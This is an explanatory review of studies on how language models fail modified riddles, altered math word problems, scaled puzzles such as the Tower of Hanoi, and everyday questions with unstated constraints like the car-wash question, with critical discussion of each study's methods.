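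In a familiar puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. The chance that two of them collide is three quarters. In one variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they follow one another round and never collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered three quarters for this variant.

Other variants are less convincing. In one, a man calls his dog from across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet". The official answer is that the dog is bald, which replaces one trick with another. The markers had to reject any explanation that didn't match the official one, so some of the replies they marked wrong may have been reasonable.

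Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also compare "thinking" with "non-thinking" models and find that the thinking models score 8 to 30 points higher. The scores match those of three pairs of models: o3 and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because each pair contains two different models, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from thinking. The stronger model also wasn't better on every puzzle, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 18 variants that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed.

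### Is a trick answer a reasonable guess?

When someone asks how a cowboy can arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, a listener may well suspect a trick, because people don't normally ask questions with such obvious answers. Riddles on the internet almost always have a trick, so a model that has read thousands of them could reasonably infer that this one does too, or that the user has mistyped a famous riddle.

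Fascendini and colleagues answer that it doesn't matter whether we call this pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the model doesn't check whether the question it was given needs a trick. This concedes a lot, because if the model has noticed the edit and chosen a charitable reading, it has understood the question, and its mistake is much less worrying than missing the edit.

Some evidence supports the charitable explanation. In one answer to the ant puzzle, the model wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", so it had noticed the odd wording and corrected it. The memory test also fits, because a model can restore the famous version of a riddle only if it remembers that version.

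But this explanation doesn't fit the evidence well as a general account. Only nine of Fascendini's 30 edited riddles ask how something is possible, and many of Malek's puzzles ask for a number. Nothing in "What is the minimum number of river crossings?" suggests a trick. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also used the 300 kg limit in its calculations, so it didn't treat the limit as a typing error.

Malek's reworded puzzles are better evidence against the idea that models fail because they suspect a trick behind any easy question. The question about football fans is as easy as the edited question about chameleons, so a model that suspects a trick in one should suspect a trick in the other. The same goes for the other pairs, yet every model's total score was higher on the 64 reworded puzzles than on the trivialised ones. A model might still have taken a trivialised puzzle for a mistyped classic, but then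 the familiar wording would have misled it.

If models are only reading the question charitably, telling them to take it literally should also help a good deal. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions and not to assume "standard" interpretations. Scores improved by only 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The best model, Qwen, went from 49.7 to 56.4 percent correct. These models were fairly small, however, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

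People saw the same questions as the models and mostly took them literally, so the wording didn't force anyone to look for a trick. But people may have had an advantage, because each person answered a mixture of real and edited riddles and could have realised after one or two that some were straightforward. The models were given each riddle separately. Giving them the same mixture in one conversation would make the comparison fairer.

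### People also reuse old solutions

Models are not alone in applying a familiar method where it doesn't belong. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in people in 1942, with puzzles about measuring out water using three jars. A later version of the task, in *Mind the Trap*, starts with jars that hold 31, 61 and 12 units and asks for 6. The solution is to fill the second jar, then take away the first jar once and the third jar twice:

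$$61 - 31 - 2 \times 12 = 6$$

The same recipe works for ten problems in a row. The next problem has jars of 18, 48 and 4 and a target of 22. The recipe still works, but adding 18 and 4 is much easier. A later problem has jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6. Here the recipe gives 9, and the right method is to subtract 8 from 14.

People who have practised the recipe tend to keep using it when there is an easier way. When it stops working, they take longer to find the answer or never find it, according to a summary in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*. Even when they are looking for a new solution, they often start with a step from the old one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* describes it as a familiar but unsuitable solution stopping people from considering others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did something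 quite similar with the river crossing.

The Moses illusion is an even closer parallel to an edited riddle. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. One name has changed, but the rest of the question is familiar, and people give the familiar answer.

People got 80.5 percent of the edited riddles right in Fascendini's study, but most of them probably didn't know the originals, so they couldn't repeat the famous answers by mistake. They solved only about half of the original riddles, and the team excluded eight answers because the person had seen the riddle before. The study therefore shows that the edited riddles are fairly easy for people who don't know the originals, but reveals little about whether people who know them as well as the models do would make the same mistakes.

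Research on children doesn't settle the question either. Chu, O'Keeffe and colleagues, in *Stumped! Learning to think outside the box in 3-7-year old children* (2025), gave nine trick riddles to 172 children and told them the answer after each one. In one riddle, a truck driver with no headlights sees a black cow on an unlit road, and the answer is that it is daytime. Only 8.2 percent of the children gave the intended answer to their first riddle. The riddles came in three groups, each with similar solutions, and success rose from 10.5 percent on the first riddle of a group to 25.5 percent on the third. The children also did somewhat better at the start of later groups, so they seem to have learned something about looking for tricks in general.

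Fascendini and colleagues cite this study as evidence that children learn to tell trick riddles from straightforward questions, but every riddle in it had a trick. Chu and colleagues show that young children can learn to look for a trick from a handful of examples. They leave open whether those children would then see tricks in straightforward questions too. Including some straightforward questions, such as one about a driver who has his headlights on and sees a cow, would have tested this.

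An older study suggests that children don't make this mistake just because they know the usual answer. Defeyter and German (2003) gave 5- to 7-year-olds a problem they could solve only by using a tool for something other than its normal purpose. They found that success depended on whether a child thought of the tool as being for its normal purpose, not on how much the child knew about that use. The parallel with models is loose, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also performed very differently on the edited riddles, though they recalled the originals about equally well.

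People make similar mistakes, so repeating a famous answer is not by itself a sign of next-token prediction. Any system that learns from experience may reuse a solution that has worked before. To find out whether models do this more than people, a tester would need to give the edited riddles to people who can recite the originals.

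## Simple problems with changed names, numbers or length

An edited puzzle has a different solution from the famous one, so a model can fail it by using the old method. Other researchers keep the method the same and change only the names, numbers, irrelevant details or number of steps. Someone who can work out the price of three apples can also work out the price of four pears. If a model's accuracy changes a lot between such versions, it either lacks the general method or doesn't apply it reliably. Results on longer versions need more careful interpretation, because even a solver with the right method makes more mistakes in a longer calculation.

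### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a problem in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. If they all have the same parents, his sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1, whatever N is.

The team wrote four versions with small numbers and ran each one 60 times on GPT-4. The model almost always gave the right answer, two, when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never gave the right answer, five, when she had one brother and four sisters. The difference appeared whether the prompt told the model to think carefully or to give only a number. Chance can't explain a difference that large over 60 attempts.

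The average scores don't show these swings. In the journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o averaged 59 percent over the four versions, Claude 3 Opus 51 percent and GPT-4 48 percent. Most of the other conventional models stayed below 40 percent, and many never answered correctly. On the versions with low scores, asking a model several times and taking the most common answer wouldn't have helped, because the most common answer on those versions was wrong.

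Two of the four versions mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first, a difference the team's description doesn't suggest. GPT-4 did best on a version that starts with the brothers and worst on one that starts with the sisters, so the order may have mattered as well as the numbers. Neither change should affect someone who understands the family, so GPT-4's performance is still brittle, but we can't tell which change caused the failure.

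To check whether the models lacked some basic skill, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the puzzle's first sentence but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had scored close to zero on some versions of the original did well on all three questions, and the large swings in accuracy between versions mostly disappeared.

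The question about the girls is the most informative of these, because it has the same answer as the original and also requires the model to count Alice. The models could therefore do the sum and identify Alice as a girl, but they often failed to count her as one of her brother's sisters. The original is somewhat harder than the control questions because it requires the extra step of taking her brother's point of view. But all four versions require that step, so it can't explain why GPT-4 solved one and failed another.

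Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after Nezhurina's team published the puzzle. It solved nearly all the original versions, even with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a new version that included both. The team suspects contamination, meaning that the original problem had entered the training data. To show that this was possible, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from near zero to near 100 percent on most of the original versions, but it still did poorly on the one with both Alice and Bob.

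This shows that contamination could produce Claude's pattern of results, but not that it did. One month leaves little time for a new puzzle to get into a model's training data, and the version with two named siblings may simply be harder to follow.

Reasoning models did better. To reduce the chance that the models had seen the questions in training, the team tested them on newer problems, including one about male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters. The answer to the friends problem also has the form M + 1. The table compares scores on it with scores on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students.

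| Model | AIME 2024 (% correct) | Friends problem (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0 | 7.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 0.3 |

Averaged over the friends problem and two harder ones, the largest conventional models scored well below 20 percent. DeepSeek R1 scored much higher, but its accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the friends problem that differed only in their numbers. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70 percent on the three problems, and their accuracy varied only weakly between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues don't rule out contamination for these two, since OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B scored 0.3 percent, which is so low that it was probably making the same mistake nearly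 every time.

The Alice study is good evidence that the failures are real and that a change which shouldn't matter can cause them. It's weaker evidence about next-token prediction, because the team didn't measure how common each wording or pair of numbers is in ordinary text. The team also acknowledges that the problems aren't very diverse. The journal version appeared in January 2026, but the reasoning models in it date from 2024 and 2025.

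### School arithmetic with new numbers

GSM8K is a collection of school math word problems that developers have often used to compare models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study mostly from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting problems to 25 models. Each prompt also included eight worked examples of other problems.

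They also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The longest version adds a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25 percent discount on bills above $10, which brings the price to $18. In a separate set of problems, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer.

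| Model | Original 100 problems (% correct) | New names and numbers (% correct) | Two extra conditions (% correct) | Irrelevant statement (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3, pretrained | 44.0 | 40.0 | 3.9 | 16.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, assistant | 56.0 | 50.0 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, assistant | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
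| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered the best models' scores only slightly. Twenty-two of the 25 models scored lower than on the original problems, but GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a point. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Some of the drop may be ordinary arithmetic error, because the new problems have more three-digit answers. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9 percent of its individual calculations right on the original problems and 98.3 percent on the new ones. Over four calculations, that difference would account for about two of the eight points it lost.

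In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov criticised Mirzadeh's team for comparing the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. The original score comes from only 100 questions, and a model that gets 80 percent of such questions right will often score 76 or 84 on a particular hundred by chance. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

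They defend their other finding, that scores vary from one set of 100 problems to the next, by arguing that someone who really understands a school problem should get it right with any names, so there should be almost no variation. That is a reasonable ideal, but Gemma's scores varied by about three points between sets, and chance alone would give about four at its level of accuracy, so the variation isn't surprisingly large for a model that is sometimes wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues also conclude that the study doesn't firmly establish that strong models fail, and that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B did well on the changed problems.

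The irrelevant statement lowered accuracy much more. GPT-4o's drop of about 32 points is far too large for the statistical objection to explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are slightly smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies for $291, and the problem includes the fact that prices were 10 percent lower last year. o1-preview subtracted 10 percent and answered $261.90, although the question was what he should pay now.

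The wording of some of these questions encourages the mistake, though. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation doesn't affect the official answer, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated food. This is a sensible reading, because school problems rarely include a number for no reason, and a pupil might also try to use every one. The kiwi question is a fairer test, because small kiwis obviously still count as kiwis.

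Comparing the two Mistral models roughly separates the effects of pretraining and post-training. The pretrained model's score fell from 40.0 to 16.7 percent when the problems contained an irrelevant statement, so this weakness was there before Mistral turned the model into an assistant. The assistant lost even more points. That is only one pair, and the study's other pairs are less useful. For example, Gemma 2 9B and its assistant have identical scores on the original problems, the new numbers and the irrelevant statements, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

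*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the models of 2026, describes the study as still commonly referenced. But the newest models in the study date from September 2024, and the results of the best one, o1-preview, already made the study's main finding partly out of date. Adding two conditions to a problem didn't lower o1-preview's score, and only adding an irrelevant statement still lowered it substantially.

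### Easy steps, many times over

Malek's team, who wrote the trivialised puzzles, also used a program to generate tasks that become longer without requiring new ideas. In one task, a model must count how often certain words appear in a paragraph. With one word and a short paragraph, all seven models solved at least 95 percent of the problems within five attempts. With six words and a longer paragraph, o1 solved 95 percent, but DeepSeek R1 solved 35 percent, GPT-4o 30 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking none. On much longer paragraphs, o1 also fell below 40 percent.

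When asked to count a single letter in a paragraph, o1 was right every time, while none of the other six models got above 30 percent, even on the shorter paragraphs. The length of the text can't fully explain this, because those six models could usually count how often a word appeared in a paragraph of that length. Tokenization, which hides individual letters from the models, probably contributes, as it does with "strawberry".

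In another task, the model has to say which of four assignments of true and false makes a logical formula true. Each step is easy. If P is true and Q is false, for example, then "P and Q" is false, and the solver uses that result in the next step. Malek's team varied how deeply the formulas were nested, and the models made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper. The amount of work can grow very quickly with depth. If every "and" or "or" joins two parts, a formula with four levels of nesting can contain up to 15 of them, and one with twelve levels up to 4,095, though the random formulas in the test may have been smaller.

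Malek and colleagues suggest three causes. Models may overlook something in a long text, or look for a quick way to eliminate options instead of working through the formula. They may also make a small mistake in one of many steps. The last cause needs no misunderstanding of the problem. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and it never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting all n steps right is

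$$P = p^n$$

If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9 percent, the chance is about 0.90. A tester who sees only final answers could therefore mistake a small difference in accuracy per step for a large difference in understanding.

The formula is a simplification, because a model can recover from a mistake by checking its work, or build on the mistake and perhaps make others more likely. It also doesn't imply that every next-token predictor must eventually drift into error, which is a separate theoretical claim. But it offers a simple explanation, other than unfamiliarity, for failures on longer problems. Counting six words isn't obviously less familiar than counting one, but it gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

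### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

This distinction was central to a debate that began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

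To move n disks, you first move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then move the largest, then put the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1, \qquad T(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so } T(n) = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. The table shows how a solver would do if it got 99 percent of its moves right and never corrected a mistake.

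| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This solver's accuracy appears to collapse, even though it is as accurate on each move with ten disks as with three. Shojaee and colleagues found a similar collapse in real models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles but only delayed the collapse on larger ones. On the smallest puzzles, models without thinking did about as well or better.

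Two other results seemed harder to explain. As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. And when the prompt included the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same size as without it. The paper concluded that reasoning models have basic limits in exact calculation and don't develop general problem-solving skills for planning.

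Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Malek and colleagues note that the reply began as a joke, though they consider some of its criticisms legitimate. Its strongest criticism was that Apple's team had included unsolvable cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, and marked the models wrong for failing them. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

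Lawsen also argued in the comment that models stop early because the list of moves is too long. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. In someone else's replication, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, well below the limit, and attributed this to models ending their answers before they run out of tokens.

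He also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one. The program is in many textbooks, so this shows that the models knew the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out. Apple found that telling models the method didn't help, which also suggests that the difficulty lies in following the steps rather than finding them.

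In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. They also reported that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten, it came within the first 100 or so of 1,023. These early errors are a good answer to the claim about length, because a model that only cuts its list short leaves moves out but doesn't make illegal ones. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek R1's choice of tokens didn't prevent the collapse.

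The position of the first mistake also shows that assuming a constant error rate is too simple. A first mistake around move 40 suggests an error rate of roughly 2 percent per move. At that rate, the model would solve the five-disk puzzle without a mistake only about half the time, but Claude was nearly perfect on it. Claude also failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Each move therefore seems to be less reliable in larger puzzles, perhaps because there are more disks to track.

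Two later studies tested whether the limit on output length explained why models failed the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the full solution. None of them ran out, so the token limit wasn't the main cause of failure in that study.

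In River Crossing, by contrast, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 actor-agent pairs across in a boat for four. That takes almost 200 crossings, but they repeat one pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where the pairs have to split up and a careless crossing breaks the rule. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty on its own. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) also considers how many moves are available at each point and how much of the puzzle each move affects.

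Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, objected more to the conclusion than to the data. In his June 2025 response, *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, he argued that the choice between real thinking and rote memorisation is a false one. As The Decoder summarises it, both people and machines reason somewhere in between. This seems right for the Tower of Hanoi. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, but a mistake wouldn't show that they didn't understand the puzzle.

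The reasoning models of 2025 made mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, before they reached their output limit and even when they were given the method. They failed to follow a known procedure reliably, which fits accumulated error better than confusion with a more familiar puzzle. The evidence doesn't support the claim that reasoning models failed River Crossing with six or more pairs, or a general conclusion about whether they can reason.

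Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so Claude may be less familiar with them. They didn't test this by counting examples or by disguising the Tower of Hanoi in new words. Gemini's success also makes this explanation less convincing as a general rule, since written solutions for 100 pairs must be very rare, yet the model solved that puzzle more easily than the one with five pairs.

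## Everyday questions with an unstated condition

The Tower of Hanoi comes with all of its rules, but someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash doesn't say that the car has to be there, which decides the answer. This is a hidden constraint, a condition that nobody states but that any workable answer must meet. Everyday requests often have hidden constraints. For example, someone who asks for the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs doesn't mention that it is too heavy for one person to lift.

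Several teams built tests around the car-wash question in 2026. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from it but tests requests with impossible premises, where the right reply is to object. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) stays closer to the original, with 100 short questions in 20 categories. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 40 percent on the five questions in its category, and GPT-4o got none right. But five questions are very few, and a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail. Tang also had no formal human baseline. The paper reports ten runs of each question but only 300 responses per model, which would be three runs.

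These scores have the same ambiguity that Li and colleagues point out in the car-wash question. If every question requires taking the car or the boat, a model that always recommends taking it scores 100 percent without considering what the errand requires. Li and colleagues therefore use matched pairs in *The Model Says Walk*, with two versions of a question that differ in a fact that changes the right answer.

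### Asking the question with and without the constraint

The gift card trip comes from one of these pairs. In the first version, a user needs to get his car washed before a road trip, and the car wash is five minutes away. In the second, he needs to pick up a gift card there for a friend's birthday.

To measure how far a model's choice depends on the constraint, Li and colleagues write $p_A$ for the probability that a model chooses the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ for the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint doesn't apply. Selectivity is the difference:

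$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always says "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is 0. A model that always says "walk" or answers at random also gets 0. Only a model that says "drive" whenever the car is needed and "walk" whenever it isn't gets 1. The average accuracy on the two versions is $(1 + S)/2$, so a selectivity of 0 means 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

The gift-card pair is easy to follow but loosely matched, because its two versions differ in the road trip and the birthday as well as in the need for the car. Li's team therefore built a stricter set of 100 pairs, CORE-100. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact and by at most two words in length. Five people answered each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four chose the action that respected the constraint when it applied and at least four chose the other action when it didn't.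 The team started with 141 candidates. It dropped one because the supposed constraint was that jewellery shops don't replace watch batteries, and many do.

In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times, choosing between two options with no system prompt.

| Model | $p_A$ (constraint applies) | $p_R$ (constraint removed) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
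| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the questions where the constraint applied, so an ordinary test would rank it first. But it also chose the constraint-respecting action 18 percent of the time when there was no constraint, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which puts it fourth. GPT-5.4 chose that action 92 percent of the time when the constraint applied and 31 percent of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

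The raters' 0.87 is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the pairs. Pairs on which people disagreed were left out, so the raters' selectivity on every remaining pair had to be at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. People who didn't help choose the pairs would probably do somewhat worse. The table therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro is better than people at this, or that Claude Opus 4.6 is worse.

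Li's team also looked at each model's most common answer to each version of a pair, which gave 1,000 cases across ten models and 100 pairs. The model switched correctly in 720 cases, kept the cautious option for both versions in 216, and kept the easy option for both in 62. On these questions, models were more than three times as likely to act on a constraint that wasn't there as to overlook one that was, although the jokes about the car wash are about models that overlook a constraint.

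Odd wording may explain part of this. The raters found the versions without a constraint less natural, scoring them 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the others. A model may respond to a strange question as if it hid a difficulty. The raters mostly saw no difficulty, but the team had selected the pairs on that basis.

### What happens when the question states the condition

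Each scenario in CORE-100 also has a version with an added clause that states the prerequisite, for example that a couch is far too heavy to carry. With this clause, the models' average accuracy on the constrained questions rose from 94 to 98 percent. Llama 4 Scout improved most, from 80 to 97 percent. To check that the gain didn't come just from adding words, Li and colleagues tested a control clause of similar length and grammar in the same position. Average accuracy with the control clause was 93 percent, almost the same as with no added clause.

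The models therefore seem able to work out what follows from the condition once it is in the text, but they sometimes fail to supply it themselves. This makes lack of knowledge an unlikely explanation for most of these errors. A user can often avoid them by adding a sentence that states the condition, provided the user has thought of it.

### How distance changes the answer

To see how strongly the need for the car affects the choice, Li and colleagues measured the preferences of seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them and read off exact probabilities. The team gave a model the car-wash question, started its reply with "Final:", and recorded how probable "walk" and "drive" were as the next word. The model didn't write an answer. Its score is the log-odds of walking:

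$$s = \ln \frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})}$$

A score of 0 means both answers are equally probable. At 2.3, walking is ten times as probable as driving, and at 4.6 it is a hundred times as probable. A negative score means driving is more probable.

The team repeated this for 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, averaging over several wordings at each distance. It then did the same for someone who wants to get coffee, which doesn't require a car. The answers to the coffee question show the model's ordinary preference, which should shift from walking to driving as the distance grows.

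A model that applied the constraint would give the car wash a negative score at every distance, and its curve would be roughly flat, because the car has to be there whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres. If a model ignored the constraint entirely, its curves for the car wash and the coffee shop would be the same. The table shows where the curves start, where they first favour driving, and the average gap between the car-wash and coffee-shop curves.

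| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | First favours driving for coffee | First favours driving to car wash | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
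| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

All seven models fall between the two extremes. The car-wash curve is lower than the coffee curve, so the errand matters, but both curves fall with distance in much the same way, with a correlation between 0.80 and 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the need to wash the car lowers the score by 2.9 on average, which divides the odds of walking by about 18. At 10 metres, the odds are still more than 100 to 1 in favour of walking. The model starts to favour driving at 2 kilometres instead of 5, so needing to wash the car has roughly the same effect as a longer walk.

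GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is the only one that favours driving to the car wash at every distance. It also preferred "drive" in all six wordings of the original question, while the other six models preferred "walk" in all of them. The errand's effect on it is not unusually large. Its shift of −2.5 is about the same as Qwen3.5-27B's, but this is enough to change its answer because its initial preference for walking is weak. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it gives walking only about 2.5 times the probability of driving. The errand shifts Qwen3-4B four times as far, but that model starts with such a strong preference for walking that it still gets the question wrong. Scores are hard to compare between models because some give more extreme probabilities to everything, but the comparison within each model is sound.

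If a model answers correctly only because its preference for walking is weak, its success shouldn't carry over well to other questions, and for GPT-OSS-120B it didn't. When the model wrote full replies to a range of questions in which some object had to be at the destination, it got only 32 percent right. It got 48 percent right on the questions of this kind in CORE-100.

Li and colleagues also ran the sweep for a petrol station and a tyre shop. The tyre question is a poor test because its official answer is to drive to a shop 80 metres away on a flat tyre. Driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and the study elsewhere lists it as an example of an action that a hidden constraint rules out. GPT-OSS-120B's weaker result on this question, where it favoured driving in four of six wordings, is therefore not strong evidence of a failure.

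The method also measures a model's initial tendency when it has to answer at once, which the model may overcome if it reasons first. GPT-OSS-20B slightly favours walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, but it would probably not recommend this if it could reason before answering.

Li and colleagues also made a rougher comparison of how much the distance and the purpose matter. They hid or replaced the phrase about washing the car, did the same with the phrase about the distance, and compared the effects on the score. Distance had the larger effect in nearly every case, by a factor of up to 38. But that factor comes from one model and one way of replacing the phrases, in which "get my car washed" became "buy a coffee" and the distance became 100 kilometres. The second change is much more extreme, so a larger effect is unsurprising. With vaguer replacement phrases, the purpose had the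 larger effect on GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers treat the factors only as a rough ranking.

The models did better in two further sweeps. In one, a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the user needed, and the team varied that shop's price. In the other, the user had bought something too heavy to carry home, and the team varied the distance. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, but the constraint shifted most of them far enough to give the right answer at every price or distance. Five of the six models tested never chose the cheaper shop, even when it was free, and four never chose to carry the item. The car wash question may be hard because the constraint has too little effect to overcome a strong preference for walking, and other everyday questions may be easy because the constraint has a larger effect.

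### Which constraints models miss

Before CORE-100, Li's team built a larger and looser test called HOB, with 500 prompts. The team ran each prompt ten times on 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts include 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint and 141 rewrites that remove it. The constraints fall into five kinds, and the car wash question belongs to the kind that was hardest for the models in both tests.

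| Kind of constraint | Example | HOB, constraint applies (% correct) | CORE-100, constraint applies (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | the car at the car wash | 61.5 | 73 |
| The method can't do the job | carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0 | 92 |
| A precondition doesn't hold | driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 | 99.5 |
| The place doesn't offer the service | tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9 | 99.6 |
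| A step or a time is wrong | the shop is closed | 81.7 | 99.7 |

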